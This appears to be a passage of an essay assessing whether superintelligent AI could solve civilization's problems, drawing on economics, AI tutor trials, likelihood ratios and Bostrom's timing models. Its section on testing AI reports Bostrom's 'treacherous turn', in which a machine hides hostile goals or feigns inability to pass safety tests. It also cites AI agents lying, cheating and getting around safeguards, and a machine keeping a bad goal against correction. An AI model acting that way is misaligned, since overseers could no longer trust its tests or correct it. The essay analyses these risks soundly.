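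He is most optimistic about health, where inventions can reduce the need for cooperation. Malaria has been hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it, so a vaccine that worked after one dose would save health workers many visits. Gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria with one or a few releases instead of a huge campaign. This resembles the invention in the ten-country example, except that each of those countries acted only for itself. Mosquitoes cross borders, so a country that released a gene drive would also be deciding for its neighbours, which raises a new question about who may decide.

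Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving. He worries that some people will refuse the benefits, as some refuse vaccines, though he expects most of them to change their minds.

### Conflicts of value

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Suppose a climate disaster will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. To decide how much to spend on preventing it now, economists apply a discount rate, which makes future losses count for less. At 1% a year, it is worth spending up to $370 billion, but at 5%, only $7.6 billion.

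Part of the discount rate is a forecast of how rich people will be in a century, and a superintelligence might improve that forecast. The rest is a judgment about how much the welfare of people not yet born should count, which no measurement can settle. Some philosophers think moral questions have correct answers that a sufficiently good reasoner could find, but voters would still have to accept the machine's answer.

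Knowing exactly what everyone wants would not be enough either. Suppose three equally large groups of voters are choosing a source of electricity. The first prefers nuclear to wind and wind to gas. The second prefers wind to gas and gas to nuclear, and the third prefers gas to nuclear and nuclear to wind. Two thirds of the voters prefer nuclear to wind, two thirds prefer wind to gas, and two thirds prefer gas to nuclear. Whichever source the government chooses, two thirds of the voters would rather have a different one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, every method of combining people's rankings violates at least one of a few conditions that most people would consider reasonable.

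Real disputes are often easier to settle, because people have misunderstood one another or overlooked a compromise. Amodei hopes AI can help citizens find common ground, and some experimental evidence supports this. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a study in which more than 5,000 people in Britain tested an AI mediator. In small groups, people wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is better than a skilled negotiator.

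In an experiment that Lisa Argyle and colleagues published in 2023, people who disagreed about gun control chatted online while an AI suggested more considerate ways to phrase their messages. The conversations improved, but the participants' views on gun policy didn't systematically change. Better conversations may be valuable even so, since people who disagree can live together more easily if they feel heard.

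Nobody in either experiment had to give anything up to agree on a statement, while each country in the emissions example has to pay 4. An AI mediator could help the ten governments draft a treaty they all liked, but each would still gain 3 by breaking it.

### War and the balance of power

Intelligence might help prevent war even though each side wants the other to lose, because war destroys things that both sides value. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that there is usually some peaceful settlement that both would prefer to fighting, so the puzzle is why they fail to reach it.

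Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both believe the first has a 60% chance of winning, the first expects 50 from fighting (60 minus 10) and the second expects 30. That totals 80, so dividing the land peacefully can leave both better off. But if the first country puts its own chance of winning at 80% and the second puts its own at 60%, they expect 70 and 50. No division of 100 can satisfy both, and they may fight.

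A forecaster that both sides trusted could correct their estimates and prevent such a war. But each side has a reason to mislead the forecaster as well as the enemy, by hiding its weaknesses and exaggerating its strength. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that countries can't bind themselves to keep their promises. A country that expects its rival to become much stronger may attack now, because it can't trust the rival to respect a settlement later. AI might make it easier to check whether a country is keeping an arms agreement, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

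Amodei sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour peace and democracy in the way he expects it to favour health. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and it could give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI, partly by denying rivals access to chips. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits with countries that supported it.

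This is a plan for winning a contest, and it might make the contest more dangerous, because a government that expected to fall permanently behind would have the reason Fearon described to strike early. Amodei admits that the plan would require extraordinarily wise decisions and that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely".

If the democracies gained the lead, he thinks AI could help dissidents organize against dictators, make courts more impartial and help citizens obtain public services they are entitled to. The last looks the most achievable, since it mostly takes patience and knowledge of the rules. He calls all these ideas somewhat vague and possibly utopian. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

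### How quickly people adopt AI

Even a solution that nobody opposes has to be put into use. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. Companies first have to turn a model into useful products, and then people have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and organized workers.

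Narayanan and Kapoor find a similar gap between access to AI and use of it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor also think societies won't, and shouldn't, let AI systems run large numbers of experiments on people to learn which economic policies work.

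The AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals took years to approve specialized software, but 76% of doctors in one survey were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have built it, and a superintelligence might then persuade officials to reduce bureaucracy.

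The reply is convincing about AI research, but less so about climate change, poverty and conflict. An economy can't decarbonize unless slow adopters change too, including the owners of steelworks and old houses. If armies adopt AI faster than aid agencies or diplomats do, rapid adoption could make conflict worse.

More recent evidence supports both sides. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that consumers and firms are rapidly adopting AI, but that most firms use it little or not at all.

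### Trials of AI tutors

Education is a small-scale example of how much adoption matters. An AI tutor doesn't require a treaty, but pupils must be willing to use it. Two randomized trials from 2026 and an earlier experiment produced very different results.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of an AI tutor with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. In half of the 48 classes, teachers used the tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs. These pupils' scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than the other pupils', enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

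The teachers introduced each lesson, led a discussion and summed up, and *Teaching with Gemini* describes their role as no less essential than the AI's. Stronger pupils gained more, and the effect shrank by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation lower a pupil started. A pupil one standard deviation below average would therefore have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. A tutor like this could raise average results while widening the gap between pupils.

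*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Those with access to Khan Academy's exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what other research would predict from the exercises alone. Almost all the pupils tried the tutor, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises results by around 0.3 standard deviations. LA School Report describes another AI programme that pupils used for two to five minutes a week, although they were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions.

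Access to AI can even make results worse. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment, published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025, in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without it. This may be because they let the AI do work they would have learned from. A version that gave guidance instead of answers avoided the harm.

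The trials differ in too many ways to show exactly what caused their different results. But the tutor in Tennessee was free, part of compulsory sessions and one click away, and most pupils still rarely asked it for help. A more intelligent tutor might be better at getting their attention, but knowing more mathematics wouldn't be enough.

### Economic growth so far

If AI were already relieving the economy's main shortages, output per hour should be rising noticeably faster. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that.

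These figures come from one economic model and measure the effects of spending on AI and of rising share prices, not what people achieve by using AI. Furman believes productivity is beginning to benefit too, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects so far, and think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI. But they expect large and lasting effects eventually. Sceptics can fairly say that today's AI hasn't transformed the economy, but electricity hadn't either at a comparable stage.

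Predictions of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss double-digit growth within that time. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a year, as Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports.

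Much of the disagreement is about how widely people will use AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* includes a scenario in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it. Economic growth in that scenario is twice the normal rate, so a country that normally grows by 2% a year would grow by 4%. That is well short of the 10% that Anthropic's chief executive has suggested for the developed world.

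## What "no evidence" proves and does not prove

The fullest academic version of the no-evidence objection is *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, by Tanya de Villiers-Botha, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University. It is a 2025 chapter of *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, a collection on AI ethics. De Villiers-Botha accepts that machines with human-level abilities seem possible in principle and might be worth some risk, but doubts nearly everything that enthusiasts expect to follow.

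### Why de Villiers-Botha presumes failure

De Villiers-Botha first considers a machine with the greatest possible ability of every kind. Nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing time that its answer to climate change would come too late. To be useful soon, a machine would have to be more limited, so that it could ignore irrelevant information and work within human deadlines and budgets. But engineers who limited it might accidentally remove whatever it needed to find the answer. The machine would also need enough autonomy to set its own goals, and some of those goals might be bad for people.

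A solution to world poverty would have to work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone, and there may also be no such solution. De Villiers-Botha knows of no theory that explains why a machine with fluent language should acquire social skill or scientific creativity. The chapter concludes that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that without it people have to assume failure is much more likely than success.

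Low odds are reasonable because a superintelligence will solve a given problem only if all four premises are true of it. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only 24%. Other parts of the objection are weaker. Requiring a solution to be acceptable to everyone is too strict, since no vaccine or tax has ever met that standard. And language models proved famous theorems even though nobody had a theory that predicted they would.

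The last step, from "no evidence" to "unlikely," is the least secure. A doctor with no test results has no reason to be confident that a patient has an infection, but that doesn't make an infection unlikely. To conclude that it is unlikely, the doctor needs either evidence against it or a reason to think such infections are rare. Whether a lack of evidence for superintelligence makes it improbable depends on which evidence is missing.

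### Four meanings of "no evidence"

"No evidence" can mean that no example exists. There is no example of superintelligence, which Newport calls a fairy tale, but in 1902 there was no example of a powered aeroplane either. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) discusses a video in which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues from the lack of an example that nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build something smarter than people, because anyone who could would have built it already. She concludes that there is "no rational basis" for concern that AI will become smarter than people.

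Häggström replies that nothing in Hattiangadi's argument is specific to AI, so it would apply to every technology that doesn't exist yet. Economists' growth forecasts would be baseless too, since they assume inventions that nobody has made. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. By Hattiangadi's reasoning, Roosevelt should have ignored them.

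The reply works, although Rutherford is a convenient example, since people forget the dismissed technologies that never arrived. The 1939 letter was also based on chemists' discovery of nuclear fission months earlier, not just a general faith in progress. A more direct reply is that developers don't have to specify a model's operations, because training finds them. Nobody could have listed the steps of the Riemann proof in advance either.

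"No evidence" can also mean that nobody has made a direct test. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, describes how they calculated the margin of safety and found it satisfactory. They could trust the calculation because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. We have no comparable laws for calculating how far a machine could surpass people. This is a problem both for confident optimists and for anyone confident that a machine can't far surpass us.

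People who say there is "no evidence" often mean only that the evidence is indirect, which is true. Brains show that matter can think, mathematicians and AI systems have resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, and Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. All of this bears on whether a superintelligence is possible, though none of it is an observation of one.

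Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even though they are sometimes informative. She thinks strict rules are worth having because they let people with very different starting beliefs agree on something. She suspects that looser rules for policymaking would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to good AI regulation. But she doesn't think "speculative" should mean "dismissible". Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus formed. He was right, but plenty of other speculation from 1896 was wrong, so the label is little help in judging whether a claim is true.

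Finally, the evidence may contradict a claim. In 2025 METR published a randomized trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced software developers slightly slower. Anyone who said then that AI didn't speed up programming could cite this trial. When METR tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, some developers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they feared having to do their normal tasks without AI. This suggests the tools had improved, though people can enjoy a tool that doesn't save them time.

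Confusing these meanings can be dangerous. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early 2020 people said there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could cause a pandemic. They were right that nobody had proved it could, but many listeners must have concluded that a pandemic was unlikely. De Villiers-Botha shows that no superintelligence exists and that the case for superintelligence is indirect. Presuming failure also requires evidence against success or a reason to start from low odds.

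### How much a result should change the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis. It is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

The numbers in the following examples are invented. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% probability, that machines can far surpass people in most fields. A machine then proves a famous theorem. The person thinks such a proof is five times as likely if machines can far surpass people as it is if they can't, so the odds become 5 to 9, or about 36%.

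The absence of a superintelligence so far has much less effect. If someone will build one by 2050, there might be a 95% chance that none would exist by December 2026, compared with 100% if no one will. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, which lowers a 10% probability that one will be built by 2050 to 9.5%. If none existed in 2049, that would count heavily against the hypothesis.

This also explains the rule about extraordinary claims. Orsi (2026), in *Extraordinary claims vs. extraordinary evidence*, asks why people believe a friend who says he took the bus but not a friend who says a flying saucer abducted him. Suppose the friend is 100 times more likely to make either statement if it is true than if it is false. If the chance that he took the bus was one in four before he spoke, it is now 97%. If the chance that he was abducted was one in a billion, it is now about one in ten million. The friend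 is equally honest in both cases, but abductions are so rare that his word isn't enough.

| Starting probability | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 | After a ratio of 5 | After a ratio of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 5% | 99% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 36% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 49% | 83% | 99.99% |

People who start with very different beliefs will still be far apart after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, while a ratio of 10,000 brings them all to near certainty. Cotra thinks science exists to find evidence that strong. Nobody has it for superintelligence, so reasonable people can look at the same theorems and still disagree. The rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence can't settle the disagreement, because it gives no way to determine whether a claim about superintelligence is extraordinary.

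A result may also be evidence for one premise but not another. Suppose the person who moved from 10% to 36% thinks a superintelligence would have a 5% chance of ending poverty if someone built it. A theorem about prime numbers is no reason to change the 5%, since it has nothing to do with corrupt officials or trade policy. The chance that someone builds the machine and it ends poverty therefore rises from 0.5% to 1.8%, which is still very low.

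People also can't count similar results as independent evidence. After one AI system has proved a famous theorem, it is much less surprising when a similar system proves another. If three theorems each had a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 125:9, a probability of 93%. If the first had a ratio of 5 but the second and third had ratios of only 1.2 and 1.1, the probability would reach 42%.

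Even the ratio of 5 depends on what one expects if the hypothesis is false. Marcus thinks AI does well in mathematics because computers can check proofs. On that view, the theorems were likely whether or not machines can surpass people elsewhere, so their ratio is close to 1. A big discovery in a field where results are hard to check would have a much higher ratio, because it would be unlikely on Marcus's view.

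### The burden of proof

Arguments about the burden of proof are about who should lose if the evidence doesn't settle the question. In a criminal court the prosecution loses, because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. An acquittal doesn't mean the defendant is probably innocent. Similarly, presuming that a promise will fail may be a sensible rule for deciding whether to accept pollution in return for it, but we can't infer from that rule how likely the promise is to come true.

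Narayanan and Kapoor use a related idea when they call some risks "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophe from misaligned AI in this category, but not nuclear war, because they think most of the uncertainty there is about how events will unfold.

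The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war are subjective too. The middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. The project concedes that AI is harder to forecast. It mainly objects to people who are very uncertain but act as if they were certain of safety. That would be a mistake with an asteroid, and it would be equally wrong to expect wonderful results from superintelligence because we are very uncertain about it.

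### Which past cases to compare

Starting odds usually come from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. The choice of class can decide the argument before anyone looks at the evidence. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) recalls that in 1014 the Archbishop of York told his listeners that the world was "nearing the end". If predictions about superintelligence belong in the same class as that prophecy, their starting odds of being right are close to zero.

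Failed prophecies of doom are a biased sample, however, because nobody would be alive to count one that came true. Failed promises of paradise don't have this problem, so they are a fairer comparison for the optimistic claim. They still differ from AI forecasts in one important way, because medieval preachers had no way to measure how fast the events they predicted were approaching.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject treating it like a separate species. Their comparison suggests that AI's effects will be very large but take decades. They also say there is no useful reference class for AI risk. The two positions are compatible, since electricity might be a good guide to how quickly firms adopt AI and a poor guide to whether it could cause a catastrophe. But if no reference class is useful, none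 can justify a confident low estimate of the risk either.

At the start of the COVID pandemic, people forecasting its course had to choose between a reference class and a trend. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" observed that most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time, and thought the worst outcomes unlikely even if they couldn't say why. Cowen noted that base rates often do better than experts, but he was becoming worried.

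The growthers were right that time, but the AI Futures Project, which uses the episode against sceptics, admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. A trend deserves more trust when people understand what drives it and what might stop it. An epidemic grows because each patient infects others, and it slows when few people are left to infect. AI may improve in a similar way, by speeding up AI research, but nobody knows when harder problems or a shortage of chips will slow it.

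### Doubting the speed but not the direction

Williams starts from the principle that crazy things rarely happen, but reaches a more moderate conclusion than de Villiers-Botha. He divides the enthusiasts' view into three predictions. The first is that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years. The second is that this will quickly lead to systems far more capable than the best people at almost every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

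Each prediction has a direction, a speed and a scale, and Williams doubts only the speed and scale. He calls this position "responsible AI scepticism". It rules out dismissing current systems as fancy autocomplete, or denying that AI can do things it plainly does.

The distinction matters because the enthusiasts' dates are much of what makes their view extraordinary. Expecting a superintelligence by 2029 requires far stronger evidence than expecting one by 2100. A person could reasonably put the chance at 5% by 2029 and 60% by 2100, which would make them a sceptic about this decade but a believer about the century.

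De Villiers-Botha's objection is therefore strongest for problems with a deadline. A superintelligence that arrived in 2070 would be too late to prevent much of the damage from climate change, but a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2070 would still be worth having. Williams's version of the objection disputes only speed and scale. Williams accepts that sceptics who argue this way can call the optimistic claim premature or exaggerated, but not false.

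### Whether anyone could test the claim

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom objected to the idea that engineers could make sure a very capable machine would act for people's benefit by testing it in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. He argued that a machine with hostile goals might behave well until it was too strong to stop, and he called this a "treacherous turn".

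In the 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning with a defence of belief in God. Some suffering seems pointless, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. Many atheists infer that it probably is pointless, and that a good and all-powerful God would have prevented it. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons people can't understand, so people can't tell whether suffering that seems pointless really is. Bostrom likewise denies that people can tell from a machine's behaviour whether it is really benevolent.

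Critics of sceptical theism say it leads to moral paralysis. A believer who found an injured child tied to a tree couldn't rule out that helping would prevent some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar problem, though only for beliefs about AI. If a clever machine might pretend to be stupid, as Bostrom allows, then IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson could already have been dangerous and waiting for its chance.

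Danaher sees two opposite conclusions that could follow from this and doesn't choose between them. One is that the reasoning is absurd, like refusing to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises don't guarantee it, and that people should carry on with cautious testing. The other is that the reasoning is correct and people should stop all AI research, since good behaviour would never show that a machine was safe.

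Likelihood ratios suggest a less extreme conclusion. With invented numbers again, suppose a new machine has a 50% chance of being benevolent, a 40% chance of being hostile and bad at hiding it, and a 10% chance of being hostile and good at hiding it. These three kinds of machine pass a safety test 99%, 20% and 90% of the time, respectively. If the machine passes, the chances become 74%, 12% and 14%. The engineers have learned a good deal, but skilled deceivers now account for more than half of the remaining danger, and repeating the test would do little to expose them.

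Deceptive machines seem less far-fetched than they did in 2015. Cotra writes that there are now thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards to finish a task. Since people caught those agents, many current systems are evidently not skilled deceivers, but nobody knows how many other agents escaped notice.

Tests of ability are much more reliable. A machine can't fake a proof that a sound checker accepts, so success is strong evidence of ability. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a machine can pretend that it can't prove a theorem. People can therefore test whether a machine outperforms the best humans, one field at a time, more easily than whether it will use its abilities for their benefit. Danaher observes that people would recognize short-term benefits by experiencing them, but couldn't be sure that the machine was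 good for them in the long run.

Either side can also make its own view untestable, optimists by saying after every failure that the next model will succeed, and sceptics by saying after every success that the task didn't need real intelligence. Both can avoid this by naming a result and a date in advance.

### How both sides' forecasts have turned out

Williams reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. The Riemann proof also surprised superforecasters.

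An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one such miss doesn't discredit a forecaster. But it is evidence in favour of forecasters who gave the event a higher probability. Someone who had said 23% would beat the superforecasters on this question by a likelihood ratio of ten. The fairest comparison would use every question in the tournament, since critics naturally pick the worst misses.

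Williams contrasts the Olympiad forecast with a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about how AI would develop up to 2026, which Williams thinks has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo later led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. His earlier success is a reason to take the later forecast seriously, but a weaker one than it seems, because steady improvement is easier to forecast than what happens when machines take over AI research.

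Early predictions about AI were too optimistic. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but this took until 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the 20th century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes an "AI winter" from about 1975 to 1995, when the term "AI" was in disrepute.

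Simon and Newell correctly predicted that a computer would win at chess but were wrong about when. Williams's distinction between direction and speed fits this case, but it can't excuse every missed date, because a prediction with no deadline can never fail. The AI Futures Project similarly complains that sceptics don't commit to dates. It couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any particular year, and had to guess from their analogies that they expect it to take 50 to 100 years. Narayanan and Kapoor do deserve credit for making a specific prediction about geopolitical forecasting, which has held so far.

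In recent years, optimists have done better at predicting what AI would be able to do, and sceptics at predicting how slowly this would change the world. AI proved theorems much sooner than most forecasters expected, but it hasn't yet sped up drug development or raised productivity much. These are only a few cases, so the sceptics might not remain more accurate about practical effects.

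## What the claim can justify doing now

The fourth premise of the optimistic claim is that people would carry out a superintelligence's solutions for everyone's benefit. That is far from certain, because the same abilities would make the machine both useful and dangerous. The expertise needed to design a vaccine against any virus would also be enough to design a virus. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists expert-level virology as one of three AI capabilities that create grave risks, along with highly sophisticated cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI research.

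*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that not building such a machine would prevent its harms but also deprive everyone of its benefits. It proposes blocking only the harmful uses. This might stop a terrorist from getting help with a pathogen, but it wouldn't restrain the machine's owners, who would decide which uses to block.

In 2003 Bostrom thought it might matter little how the benefits were divided, because even a tiny share would give a person a very long and good life. The machine's owners could then be generous while giving up little, but they might still choose not to share. Factory owners today depend on workers and customers, but the owners of a machine that could do any job would need other people much less. Competition could also make them careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the prospect of global dominance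 could set the United States and China racing and lead them to neglect safety, though China doesn't yet appear determined to race.

Bostrom also argued that a machine with a friendly goal would keep it, since changing that goal would make the machine less likely to achieve it. The same reasoning applies to a machine with a bad goal, so a mistake in the initial goal could be permanent.

### Davis on intelligence and power

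In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) objects that Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence*, treats great intelligence as near omnipotence. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous physical power. Davis replies that much larger increases came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might have no great advantage over a person, just as an elephant has no great advantage over a mouse despite its far bigger brain. He adds that a faster machine only saves time, because a slower one could eventually do the same work.

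Davis finds the assumption of omnipotence most obvious in the benefits Bostrom promises, which include ending war and virtually eliminating the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. His objection therefore weakens the hope that a superintelligent machine would solve our problems as well as the fear that it would overpower us. If intelligence alone can't defeat the world's armies, it probably can't make governments cut their emissions either.

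The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that a machine could have a decisive advantage without being omnipotent, as humans have over chimpanzees. Saving time can also be a huge advantage, since a machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. But MIRI accepts that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, building it might take up most of the time. Such delays would slow a machine trying to seize power as well as one trying to cure cancer.

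### Accepting the hope without the fear

A person can consistently fear that a superintelligent machine would cause harm and doubt that it would solve civilization's problems, because harm often takes less cooperation than help. Ending poverty would require millions of people to change what they do, while one laboratory could release a pathogen. Someone who agrees with Davis about power could still fear even a machine with modest power.

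A person can also consistently accept the hope and reject the fear for some problems. Designing a cancer drug takes much less power than defeating eight billion people, and doctors can test the drug before they use it. But this reasoning applies to a more limited machine than the one Bostrom described. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to end war whether or not governments cooperate assumes that it could overrule them, and has to explain why it would do so only for good purposes.

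Davis's explanation is that teaching ethics to a machine is one of the easier problems in AI. He argues that a machine good at manipulating people would have to understand their morality, and he sees no technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. He suggests telling it to do nothing that most of a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. The people have to be dead so that the machine can't manipulate their opinions.

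MIRI answers that a machine could understand morality without adopting it, just as a con artist can understand a victim's motives without sharing them. The many recent cases of AI agents lying and cheating to finish a task also suggest that getting machines to behave well is harder than Davis expected.

The philosopher Petersen (2016) is more hopeful in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He argues that a superintelligence's goals would be too complex for anyone to program, so it would have to work them out by reasoning, which could lead it to ethics. He acknowledges the objection that a perfectly consistent reasoner might still want to maximize suffering. His argument gives some reason to think a good outcome is more likely, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

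Davis doesn't rely on his own argument either. He says he wouldn't object to rules that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence, since something can always go wrong.

### Bostrom's case for building soon

Bostrom argued in 2003 that people should build a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because of the order in which technologies arrive. If a superintelligence is possible, he reasoned, people will probably build one eventually and have to face its dangers. Once it exists, it could protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

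Suppose that superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that nanotechnology has a 10% chance unless a superintelligence is there to prevent it. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 28%. But if the extra time lets researchers halve the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first is only 19%, and waiting is slightly safer. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on how much safety research would achieve in the meantime.

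Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a different argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average. With a superintelligence, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the machine kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

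(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

The model assumes that a superintelligence that didn't kill everyone would certainly deliver the longer lives. If it had only a 10% chance of delivering them, and people otherwise still had 40 years left, the highest acceptable risk of it killing everyone would be 77%. That limit would fall to 25% with a 1% chance and to 3% with a 0.1% chance. Doubts about whether intelligence is the bottleneck in medicine therefore greatly affect the result.

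Waiting might make the machine safer, but people would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best number of years to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

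In the model, with a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is about nine years if research reduces the remaining risk by 10% a year, and about four years if it reduces it by 50% a year. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best because waiting lowers the risk too little. Even after the nine-year wait, the recommended launch still carries a 19% chance that everyone dies.

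More elaborate versions of the model lead Bostrom to the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment, since safety researchers would learn fastest once they could study the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret military programmes or become permanent, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

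In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work, but including them could reverse his result. His own earlier research found that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that risks of a few per cent might be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger ones.

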